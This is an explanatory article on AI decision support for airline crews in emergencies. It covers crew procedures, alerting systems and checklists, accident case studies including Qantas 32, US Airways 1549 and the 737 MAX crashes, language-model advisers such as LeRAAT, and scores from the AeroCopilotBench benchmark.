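# AI decision support for flight crews during in-flight emergencies

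## What pilots do in an emergency and where advice can help

Decision support for flight crews is software that helps pilots handle a problem in flight by showing what has failed, which procedure applies or where they could land. These advisory systems offer information or a recommendation, and the crew decides and acts. Simple forms, such as warning lights and messages on a screen, have been in airliners for decades. Newer ones use artificial intelligence to interpret a failure or compare airports, and researchers are still testing most of these in simulators. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator to study a digital assistant meant for all phases of flight.

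An airliner normally has two pilots. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's state, runs checklists and cross-checks the other pilot's actions. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and captains differ over which role they take when something fails.

### One engine failure, from the bang to the landing

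United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777 bound for Honolulu, left Denver at about 13:04 on 20 February 2021. The captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. At about 12,500 feet, the pilots added power to climb quickly through forecast turbulence. Five to seven seconds later, the voice recorder picked up a loud bang when a fan blade in the right engine broke off. The engine shut down without a command from the crew, and a fire warning appeared on the crew alerting system, which detects failures, ranks them and shows messages.

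The pilots' first job is to keep control of the aircraft, because the remaining engine's thrust pulls the nose to one side. The crew levelled off immediately, according to Mentour Pilot's *NTSB Update*. Next the pilots identify the failure. They have to be sure which engine is affected, since the actions that follow will shut one down and a 777 has only two. Some of those actions may be memory items, steps that pilots know by heart because there may be no time to look them up.

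The pilot monitoring then finds the checklist in the quick reference handbook, the crew's book or electronic file of checklists for abnormal and emergency situations. One pilot generally reads each item aloud and the other confirms the action or the position of the control, which the Flight Safety Foundation recommends to guard against forgotten steps. Even simple items can be urgent. In an engine fire on the ground that the NTSB investigated, the third checklist item was to move the engine's fuel switch to cutoff. The fuel valve closed about 28 seconds after the failure began, and Boeing estimated that some 97 gallons of fuel had spilled.

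The crew of flight 328 declared an emergency, completed several checklists and discharged both fire bottles into the engine. The fire warning stayed on until shortly before landing, then stopped while the engine was still burning. The NTSB concluded that heat had probably damaged the detection system. Software relying on the same sensors would have wrongly concluded that the fire was out.

Choosing an airport was easy this time because Denver was a few minutes behind. To save time, the pilots decided not to dump fuel and accepted a landing above the normal maximum weight. Before an approach, the pilot flying briefs the other on the runway, the speeds and anything that will differ from a normal landing. The 777 touched down at 13:28, about 19 minutes after the bang.

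Crews look up much of the material for that last part on an electronic flight bag. This is a tablet or similar device that holds documents and performance tools, and it is usually separate from the aircraft's certified systems. In *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, Niermann, Küls and colleagues describe a common type, a commercial tablet that sits in an approved bracket, draws power from the aircraft and receives data from some of its systems. Their advisory software, a DLR prototype, runs on such a tablet.

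When the choice of airport is less obvious, many airline pilots use a routine called FORDEC, which dates from the 1990s. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, describes a scenario given to 14 pilots that shows what each step involves. An Airbus A320 is flying from Stockholm to Rome on a day of strong winds when its rudder jams over the German Baltic coast. The main fact is that the aircraft can now land with no more than 15 knots of crosswind. The options are the airports within reach. The crew weighs the risks and benefits of each, considering its wind, runway, distance and the fuel that would be left. They then decide on one, fly towards it, and check on the way whether it is still a good choice, because the wind may have turned.

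### Seconds, minutes and hours

How much a crew can do in an emergency depends on the time available. Some emergencies, such as an engine failure just after lift-off or another aircraft on a collision course, leave only seconds to respond. The crew has no time to read a list of options and relies on practised responses. The only useful advice is then a single instruction that needs no interpretation, such as a command to climb.

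Other emergencies last minutes. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a 2005 NASA review by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes of how crews handle failures, describes a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, largely from memory. One of the pilots had time to consult the written checklists only twice, once for a landing speed and once for the evacuation. In 2018 a Southwest Airlines 737 lost an engine and cabin pressure and landed in Philadelphia 17 minutes later, according to Fear of Landing's *In the cockpit of Southwest flight 1380*. The NTSB found that the pilots had not performed every checklist for an engine failure or fire, FOX 4 reported in *NTSB favors redesign of engine part on Boeing 737s*. Both crews were choosing what to leave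 out. Software could have helped the 1988 crew by giving them the landing speed, which is one number, but they would hardly have had time to read a page of analysis.

A sick passenger or a hydraulic leak in cruise may leave the crew an hour or more to decide what to do, but their options change while they deliberate. Niermann and colleagues cite simulator work in which choosing a diversion airport (one other than the planned destination) took up to 20 minutes. An airliner at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be, and a better one may have become available without anybody noticing.

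Designers disagree about how much their tools should cover the most urgent emergencies. Paul and colleagues deliberately left time-critical failures out of their study, reasoning that a crew that has to land as soon as possible will head for the next suitable airport without much use of a decision tool. Niermann and colleagues built a mode for that case, alongside modes for medical and technical problems. Pilots in their workshops had told them that urgent landings always involve a high workload and sometimes involve a crew with limited ability to act. Both points are fair. Crews need help most when they have the least attention to spare for it, which argues for very short advice.

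The crew must also judge how much time they have, often on poor evidence. In 1998 the pilots of Swissair flight 111 noticed an odd smell and could not tell at first whether it came from a fire or was ordinary fumes from the air conditioning. It was a fire, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The crew selects the DLR prototype's mode, so if they misjudge the urgency, the prototype will rank airports for the wrong emergency.

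### What makes emergencies hard

Most of what a crew meets is less dramatic, and training covers a good part of it. Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports of emergency and abnormal situations that aviation staff had filed with a confidential US reporting system. They classed 22 as textbook emergencies, which generally involve a single malfunction that crews practise in the simulator and that has a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of those 22 well. Of the other 85, only 6 went well. These figures can't be used as failure rates for aviation at large, because the reports are voluntary and people tend to file them after trouble. The "not handled well" group also includes problems with materials and with people outside the cockpit. Still, the contrast is large, and it matters for advisory software. A tool that finds the right checklist for a single known failure improves on something that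 crews already do well. The room for improvement lies in situations that no checklist quite fits, where the crew also has the least to check the software's advice against.

Part of the difficulty is stress, which narrows attention to the cues that look most threatening, so a pilot may fix on one instrument and miss the others. Stress also reduces working memory, which holds information while a person reasons with it. Mental arithmetic becomes harder, and Burian and colleagues give the example of calculating the landing distance on a wet runway with reduced flaps. Well-practised motor skills hold up much better, so a stressed pilot can fly the aircraft competently and still be poor at working out what is wrong with it. Crews can also miss obvious steps. One crew with a pressurization problem at night struggled to read the checklist and realised only afterwards that they could have turned up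 the cockpit lights sooner.

A pilot running a checklist can also lose their place when air traffic control calls or the cabin crew needs an answer. In one report, a pilot who was helping the captain understand a hydraulics checklist missed an altitude restriction. Several failures at once are harder to handle, because each may have its own checklist and nobody can write a checklist for every combination.

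Checklists can fit an emergency badly even when there is only one failure. A crew whose landing gear would not retract found no checklist for it. A smoke checklist written for use in flight had pilots switch off fans that cool the equipment when the aircraft is on the ground, which caused a second fault. Designers also have to choose between brevity and completeness. Crews get through a short checklist, but it may leave out that a hydraulic failure now will affect the brakes and steering half an hour later. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian attributes much of the poor fit to designers, because many of their beliefs about when and how crews will use checklists do not match real emergencies.

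Startle and surprise are harder to separate from ordinary stress. Startle is a brief bodily reflex to something sudden, like the bang on flight 328. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what the pilot expected and what the instruments show, and it can last until the pilot has a new explanation. A Boeing 757 accident in 1996 shows how badly reasoning can break down in that state. A blocked airspeed sensor fed false readings to the captain's display and the autopilot, and the crew received contradictory overspeed and stall warnings. The pilots agreed that the backup display showed the correct speed, but they never flew by it. Instead, the first officer selected an autopilot mode to hold altitude without enough power to do so, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards. We can't tell from one accident how much of this was surprise and how much was overload. But a system that only identified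 the reliable instrument would have told the crew only what they already believed, when they needed help acting on that belief.

As Burian and colleagues described it in 2005, training did little to prepare crews for surprise. Simulator sessions ran through one malfunction after another, and instructors often reset the simulator before the crew had finished dealing with a problem. Crews rarely met a failure that had no checklist or a checklist that did not work, so when they followed the checklist for an engine fire, the fire went out. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an article on simulator research by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, pointed to several fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned in training.

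### Where crews say they want help

In *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, Würfel, Djartov and colleagues at DLR (2023) analysed interviews with pilots and videos of simulated emergencies before designing a research platform for AI in the cockpit. Pilots wanted support when workload was high, and above all with decisions. The case that stood out was suddenly needing another airport after a technical failure or a change at the destination, when the crew has to collect information, interpret it and discuss what to do.

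*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), a master's thesis written within the same project, reports that the interviewees were seven active airline pilots. For normal flying, they wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route. They also wanted a system that could interpret a technical fault and work out what it meant for the rest of the flight, because the information they get now is often too complex or too slow to interpret in a critical situation. Their conditions were that they know the criteria behind a recommendation and the age of the data, and that they train regularly with the system. Würfel and Flemisch (2024) report in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* that some feared AI results would be hard to understand or take too much effort to interpret. The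 designers therefore aimed their system at the first three steps of FORDEC (facts, options, and risks and benefits) and left the rest to the crew.

*Pilot's Perspective on Single Pilot Operation* (Zinn, della Guardia and Albers, 2023), a separate DLR interview study, reports similar views. According to Paul and colleagues, its pilots welcomed help with the FORDEC steps but insisted that the human crew make the decision and carry it out. Seven pilots is a small sample, and both studies come from an institute that builds such assistants. The interviews are good evidence of what pilots ask for, but trials are needed to show whether this help improves their decisions.

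### Four functions of advice

Software can help a crew in an emergency in four ways. It can detect that something is wrong, as the fire warning did on flight 328. It can diagnose the problem by explaining what has failed and what the failure affects. It can find the procedure that applies, and it can help the crew choose among options, such as airports. The interviewed pilots mostly asked for help with diagnosis and choice, which rely most on working memory and calculation, the abilities that stress impairs. But errors in these two functions are harder to catch. A pilot can see from a checklist's title that it is for the wrong engine, but has to redo part of the work to see that a ranking of airports used an old weather report.

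Crews already take advice on such choices from people, and it can be bad. In 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 had serious flight control trouble and were considering diverting to Los Angeles. Their dispatcher, who probably did not understand how severe the problem was, preferred that they continue to San Francisco and warned them of a long delay if they diverted. The captain objected, saying he was worried about flying past suitable airports.

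He could object because the dispatcher was advising. A system that acts on its own gives the crew no chance to object first. In 1991 an MD-81 took ice into its engines on take-off from Stockholm, and the engines began to surge. An automatic function then increased their power without the pilots' knowledge, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew the aircraft had this function.

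Leaving the decision to the crew protects against such errors only if the crew judges the advice well. Overreliance is accepting advice the crew should reject, as a crew would if it took the fact that the warning on flight 328 had stopped as proof that the fire was out. Underreliance is rejecting advice the crew should accept, as when pilots ignore a real smoke alarm because earlier ones were false.

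## Warning systems and electronic checklists already in the cockpit

The advisory software that airline crews use today consists mainly of the crew alerting system and the electronic checklist. Both follow fixed rules. Engineers decide in advance which readings should produce a message, how urgent the message is and which checklist goes with it.

### From a sensor reading to a message

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the requirements for alerts on airliners it approves. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires alerts to give the crew the information to identify a problem and determine what to do about it. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) explains how to meet that rule, though manufacturers may choose another way. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes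 the alerting system on one airliner, the Airbus A380.

To detect an overheating engine, for example, a sensor measures the temperature and software triggers an alert if the reading exceeds a limit. Many systems have several sensors for the same quantity, and the FAA accepts that the crew may not need to know when one of them fails. If a system has only one sensor, the crew should get an alert when it fails.

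Each alert has a level based on how quickly the crew must notice the problem and respond. Time-critical warnings are the most urgent and cover dangers such as nearby terrain.

| Level | Crew must notice | Crew must respond | Colour | How it gets attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Its own voice message or tone, and a display in front of each pilot |
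| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two senses, typically a light and a sound |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two senses, typically a light and a sound |
| Advisory | During normal scanning | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually a message alone |

The software then checks whether to hold the message back. The A380's system divides a flight into 12 phases, from when the electrical power comes on until five minutes after the last engine stops. It suppresses many messages during take-off and the initial climb, when a minor fault could distract the pilots from flying. Suppression also reduces nuisance alerts, which report a real condition that needs no action. But the software can identify the wrong phase. After the A380 that the ATSB investigated landed, nobody could shut down one of its engines for about three hours.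 That engine was still running, so the aircraft never reached the final phase, and messages that would normally have appeared stayed hidden.

When several things fail together, the system ranks the messages by urgency. On the A380, a more urgent failure interrupts the procedure the pilots are working through. The system can also combine several messages into one, which the FAA calls an umbrella message. In the FAA's example, an engine stops and its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply are lost too, so a single "engine shutdown" message replaces the separate ones. This is a simple form of diagnosis, but engineers did the reasoning years before the flight, and it works only for combinations they anticipated.

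Warning systems also link alerts to checklists. The A380 shows the procedure on the lower part of a central screen and a page about the affected system on another. Some alerts, such as the one for autopilot disconnection, have no checklist because pilots should know the response from training. Under the FAA guidance, manufacturers verify during certification tests that alerts lead to the correct procedure.

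A message must also disappear when the condition ends. Airbus's training manual allowed A380 crews to treat a warning that disappeared as no longer applicable and stop the procedure for it. That makes sense for a fault that comes and goes, but not when the detector has failed, as it probably did on United flight 328.

### Checklists that pilots tick and checklists that sense

Electronic checklists differ in how they record that a step is complete. On the A380, the pilot monitoring carries out each step and then ticks it off on a control panel. Ticked steps change colour, so a pilot who breaks off to answer a radio call can see where to resume. However, the software records only the tick, and a pilot can tick a step and forget to do it.

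A sensing checklist detects the position of a switch or valve and marks the step complete automatically. It can catch a step that the crew skipped and show that somebody has since moved a switch back. Pilots still have to handle steps that involve judgement, such as deciding whether smoke has cleared. They also have less reason to look at a switch when the checklist ticks the step for them.

Another weakness of sensing is that a switch can be in the right position without having had any effect. After the engine failure on the A380, the crew followed the procedure for discharging each of the engine's two fire extinguisher bottles but received no confirmation that either had discharged, even after repeating the procedure. A checklist that sensed the buttons would have marked both steps complete, while one that sensed the discharge would have left both open. The ATSB, however, listed only one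 of that engine's bottles as having lost its function.

Rule-based help works well for faults that engineers foresaw. The same readings always produce the same message, so manufacturers can test the system and pilots can practise with it. It also reduces what a crew has to remember. Once the pilots have dealt with the A380's messages, the system lists the equipment that no longer works and any procedures they must complete before descent or approach. This helps when a fault has a delayed effect, such as a hydraulic failure that will affect the brakes half an hour later.

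But the rules depend on assumptions about which parts fail together, how much time the crew has and how pilots react. Three emergencies show what happens when those assumptions are wrong. None of the aircraft had an AI adviser, so any account of what one would have needed is an inference from the investigators' findings.

### Qantas 32: a flood of messages

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32 was climbing through 7,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Sydney, with 469 people on board, when the crew heard two bangs. A turbine disc in the A380's inner left engine had burst. Fragments went through the left wing and into the belly, damaging about 650 wires.

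The first message reported an overheated turbine. The procedure was to reduce that engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning then appeared for a second or two, the overheat message returned, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew decided to shut down the engine. By then, messages were arriving about the hydraulics, electrics, flight controls, brakes and fuel. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew asked to hold near the airport while they worked through the procedures. They estimated that this would take 30 minutes, but it took about 50.

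The system had ranked the messages, but the pilots still had to decide whether to believe them. About nine minutes after the bangs, they noticed a message about the yellow hydraulic system. The engines on the right wing powered that system, but the damage was on the left, so the pilots wondered whether the alerting system itself had failed. They looked at the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over and decided to follow the messages as they appeared. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had corresponded to a real condition.

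The crew were more cautious with the fuel system. They decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the system was intact. At one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes while they tried to understand it. Some fuel procedures they had already completed came back because one procedure had reset the fuel quantity system. The crew trusted the software on the hydraulics and overruled it on the fuel, so a general instruction to trust or distrust it would have been little use to them. The ATSB found that they had managed the emergency competently.

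To calculate the landing distance, the pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight into a performance program, but the aircraft weighed 41 tonnes more than that maximum. The program returned "no result" because, for weights up to the maximum, it added a safety margin for every failed system, and the nine margins made the required distance longer than the runway. When the pilots entered the true weight, the program added the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft could land with 100 metres of runway to spare.

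The program's second result implied that a heavier aircraft would be easier to stop. The crew accepted it and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway, without using maximum braking throughout. Airbus later calculated that maximum braking would have stopped the aircraft in 2,300 metres. The program would have been more useful if it had shown the expected distance and the margin separately, because the pilots could then have seen why it had failed to give an answer.

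To do better than the alerting system, an AI adviser would have needed data on where the damage was. Nothing on the aircraft measured holes in the wing or cuts in the wiring, so the second officer had to walk into the cabin to look. On the way, a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the fuel leak on the seatback screen, which showed the view from a tail camera.

An adviser with access to that camera and a map of the wiring might have traced most of the failures to cuts in two places. It could then have grouped the messages by cause and suggested why there was trouble on both sides of the aircraft. That would have been hard because the damage had also corrupted some of the data. For example, the monitoring system registered an electrical contactor as closed when it had opened.

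Better grouping would mainly have saved time. Qantas 32 happened to have five pilots in the cockpit, including two who were there for training and checking. The ATSB thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the other three, but might have stayed in the air longer. The extra time would have mattered because fuel was leaking from the wing.

### US Airways 1549: a checklist for a higher altitude

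On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people got out. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) lists the design of emergency checklists among the safety issues.

The pilots of the A320 that struck birds near LaGuardia in 2009 had no trouble finding the dual-engine failure checklist. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. Its designers had assumed that both engines would fail above 20,000 feet, but according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft peaked at about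 3,060 feet.

The three-page checklist had three parts. The pilots got through most of the first part and had no time to start the others. They realised that they were below the best speed for restarting the engines and too low to reach it by diving. Even so, the NTSB judged this the airline's most applicable checklist, because no other gave guidance on landing or ditching without engines.

One of the captain's most useful actions was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome because it kept the flight controls in their normal mode, which protects against a stall. A short checklist for use at low altitude could have put that step near the top. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to write such a checklist and operators to adopt it.

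An AI adviser would have needed the aircraft's height and speed to detect that the checklist did not fit, and the aircraft measured both. A rule with a height limit could have selected a shorter checklist at low altitude, so that step hardly needed AI, but nobody had written the shorter checklist. A language model might have been able to condense the three-page checklist in flight, but the pilots would have had only seconds to judge whether it had left out the right steps.

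The adviser would also have needed to determine whether the engines could recover, which was much less certain. The NTSB included in-flight engine diagnostics in its list of safety issues. Ordinary engine readings can show that an engine has lost thrust without showing whether its internal parts are too damaged to run. An adviser relying on these readings might have kept the crew busy with restart attempts that could not work, or advised them to give up on an engine that would still run.

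Whether the aircraft could reach a runway was more a matter of calculation, based on its position, height and speed. Its chances of reaching one would have fallen with every second of descent, so late advice could have been dangerous. The captain chose to ditch in the river, and the NTSB concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

He then struggled to hold his intended speed on the final approach, which contributed to a hard touchdown. Simple spoken speed reminders, using data the aircraft already had, might have helped him more at that point than any diagnosis of the engines.

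### The 737 MAX accidents: one faulty sensor, several alerts

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) relies on the preliminary reports of both accidents to examine how Boeing had expected pilots to react to the failure involved.

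The 737 MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle was high. A high reading from either sensor could trigger it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. It acted without the crew's approval, like the automatic power increase on the MD-81 in 1991.

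On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts. The crew asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and later their speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down, doing so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few inputs.

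The alerts the NTSB describes showed the effects of the faulty sensor, but none identified the sensor as the cause. The stall warning was a false alarm. The alerts about disagreeing instruments were correct, but they directed the crew to procedures for unreliable instruments while the immediate danger came from the stabilizer.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer. He reconnected it, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it for the rest of the flight. The correct procedure existed and worked when the crew found it in time.

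In the second accident, the pilots did find it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the signs of the fault and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew apparently moved them there, but the stabilizer was already holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again. A sensing checklist could have shown that the switches had moved back, but it would not have relieved the force on the column.

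#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed they would retrim the aircraft immediately and carry out the runaway-stabilizer procedure from memory. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

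Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had no shaking column or disagreement alerts. These cues pointed to one procedure, while the crew of the flight before the Lion Air accident had reason to run three. The test therefore showed that pilots could handle the movement once they had recognised it, but not how soon a crew would recognise it among the other alerts.

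The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. The crews on the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched those assumptions. The NTSB saw similarities with Air France flight 447 in 2009, where successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

In the first two of its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider their safety assessments to account for every possible alert. In a third, it asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. In two more, it called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them.

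#### What an adviser could have known

Of the three cases, this one gave software the most data to work with. The aircraft had readings from both sensors, so an adviser could have detected that they disagreed. Two sensors alone can't show which one is wrong, but other data could have. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees, which is barely credible for an airliner climbing after take-off. The Lion Air error was smaller, but it had been present throughout the previous flight, so a record of that flight would have helped identify the faulty sensor.

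The adviser would also have needed information on how MCAS worked, because sensor readings could show the stabilizer moving but not why it would move again. It could then have reported that the left sensor was faulty and that MCAS was responding to it, and advised the crew to bring the nose back up with electric trim and then disconnect the trim. The crew would have needed this advice before the force on the column became too great. The advice would also have had to replace the other alerts or take priority over them, since one more message in a cockpit with a shaking control column could easily have added to the confusion.

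A conventional umbrella message might have achieved much of this if Boeing's engineers had traced the effects of a faulty sensor through all the connected systems. AI would be more valuable for combinations that nobody had worked out in advance, but those are also the hardest to test before an aircraft enters service. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and better prioritised, and then to require such tools on airliners. It did not specify whether the tools should use fixed rules or AI.

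## How language models diagnose failures and carry out emergency procedures

Fixed rules cover only the combinations of failures that engineers anticipated. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and responds to requests in ordinary language. Without a separate rule for each combination, it can produce an explanation and a list of steps for failure messages that have never appeared together before. But the explanation may be wrong, and the same request can produce different steps the next time.

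A language model can reproduce a procedure it learned in training, or other software can search the aircraft's manuals and add the relevant passages to the request. The second method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

### From a master warning to an answer

Stanford University's research assistant LeRAAT uses retrieval. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works with the flight simulator X-Plane and a simulated Airbus A320neo. The assistant only gives advice, and the pilot flies the aircraft and operates its systems.

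LeRAAT normally runs in the background until the pilot requests help or the aircraft issues a master warning or master caution, the general alerts that direct pilots to the alerting system's messages. It therefore doesn't respond on its own to problems the alerting system misses. In one of two scenarios that Schlichting and colleagues describe, the fuel in the aircraft's two wing tanks becomes unequal during cruise, and the pilot has to notice this and turn the assistant on. When an alert starts LeRAAT automatically, the advice may arrive while the pilots are still getting the aircraft under control.

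Once active, LeRAAT sends flight data, autopilot modes and all the alerting system's messages to a separate server. Some of that data may be missing or wrong. On Qantas flight 32, the data would have left out the holes in the wing and included a false reading from an electrical contactor. On United flight 328, it would have indicated that the fire was out while the engine was still burning. A language model can't recover a reading that no sensor took, but pilots can type to LeRAAT, so a crew that had seen fuel streaming from a wing could add that information if they had time.

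The server then searches the manuals, which software has already converted to plain text and cut into short, overlapping passages. A second model has converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The server makes an embedding of the current situation and selects the 10 passages whose embeddings match it most closely.

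A procedure that closely matches the emergency in meaning may still be the wrong one. The dual-engine failure checklist would have almost perfectly matched the situation of the A320 that struck birds near LaGuardia, but its designers had assumed a much higher altitude. Splitting a manual into passages can also separate a step from the condition that limits when to use it. Overlapping the passages reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

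Schlichting and colleagues don't report how often the search found the right passages. In *Virtual Co-Pilot*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured this for an earlier system they designed for a pilot flying alone. Its language model used the pilot's instruction and live instrument data to find the applicable procedure. The system was 90.5% accurate at analysing the situation and 86.5% effective at retrieving the procedure. Retrieval therefore failed about one time in seven, often enough for a crew to notice. If both figures cover the same cases, analysis and retrieval were both right in 77% to 86.5% of them. This was a preliminary study of a 2024 system, so newer ones may do better.

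LeRAAT's server also looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports so the model can suggest where to land. It does not yet use the official notices of changes such as runway closures, so the model could recommend a closed runway.

The server combines all this into a text prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o model and adds an instruction to keep the answer short. The answer appears in a window in the simulated cockpit, and the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

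Even with the right passages in the prompt, the model can invent a step or mix two procedures together. Schlichting and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to identify without a separate check. The two safeguards they list are restricting the prompts to the aviation task and having the pilot treat the answer as supplementary guidance. Neither safeguard checks the answer against the manual before the pilot reads it.

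Some questions also require calculation. In the fuel scenario, LeRAAT identifies a possible leak, and the pilot can ask how long the remaining fuel will last. Dividing the fuel on board by the engines' burn rate would overestimate the time, because fuel is also leaking out. A correct answer has to use the total rate at which the tanks are emptying.

In the other scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail while the aircraft is on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. LeRAAT advises the pilot to land despite weaker controls and brakes, because more systems could fail if the flight continues. That is sensible unless the runway is too short for the weaker brakes, which would make landing dangerous. Schlichting and colleagues describe no landing-distance calculation behind the advice.

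Late advice could be as harmful as wrong advice at that point. The server has to search the manuals, send the prompt to GPT-4o and wait for an answer. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge the danger of delay but don't report how long LeRAAT took. Beach (2026) reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that a later assistant from the same laboratory returns guidance from checklists and manuals within seconds. Twenty-four test pilots have tried it in flight. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in cruise but could be too long for a crew deciding whether to abandon an approach.

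### Testing models in a simulated cockpit

Once the right procedure is found, someone must carry out every step. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do so by giving them control of a simulated cockpit's switches. This goes further than an advisory system, because no pilot approves each action. The results are still relevant to advisory systems, because a model that leaves out a step when it acts could also leave it out of a list for the crew.

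The benchmark covers two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180 Seminole. For each aircraft, Yuan and colleagues chose six kinds of emergency from the pilot's operating handbook, the approved manual that contains its emergency procedures. They varied details such as which engine had failed and how the pilot had set the fuel controls, which gave them 73 tasks.

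In each task, the model acts as pilot monitoring. The captain is the pilot flying and gives an instruction at the start. The model then has up to 48 rounds of decisions in which it can read instruments, operate the aircraft's systems and look up information such as weather and performance data. It ends the task by submitting its work. Some facts, such as whether an engine is on fire, are hidden from the model and change only when the model carries out the necessary steps.

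Every task has goals for the aircraft's final state. Some are critical, and if the model misses one, the procedure has failed in its main purpose. The tasks also contain 259 safety constraints in total. Some forbid an action under certain conditions, such as opening the Cessna's cabin vents before a fire is out. Others always apply, such as the ban on setting a speed below 56 knots in the Seminole's engine emergencies. A third type requires the model to do something early, such as setting the best gliding speed after an engine failure. The model isn't told when it violates a constraint, and it can't undo the violation by moving the switch back.

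Yuan and colleagues checked each task by running a program that did nothing, which had to score zero, and another that followed a correct solution, which had to meet every goal without a violation. They also compared the rules with the handbooks by hand.

Each of 12 models then attempted every task three times. A run is a safety-gated success if the model meets every goal and violates no safety constraint. The safety-gated success rate is the share of all runs that meet this standard. A stricter measure is the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed.

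A task's safety-gated success rate is the fraction of its three runs that succeed. Its score on the stricter measure is 1 if all three runs succeed and 0 otherwise. A model that succeeded in two of the three runs on every task would have a success rate of 67% but score zero on the stricter measure.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both measures. The table shows its results and those of six other models from Yuan and colleagues.

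| Model | Safety-gated success | Tasks with three successes | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

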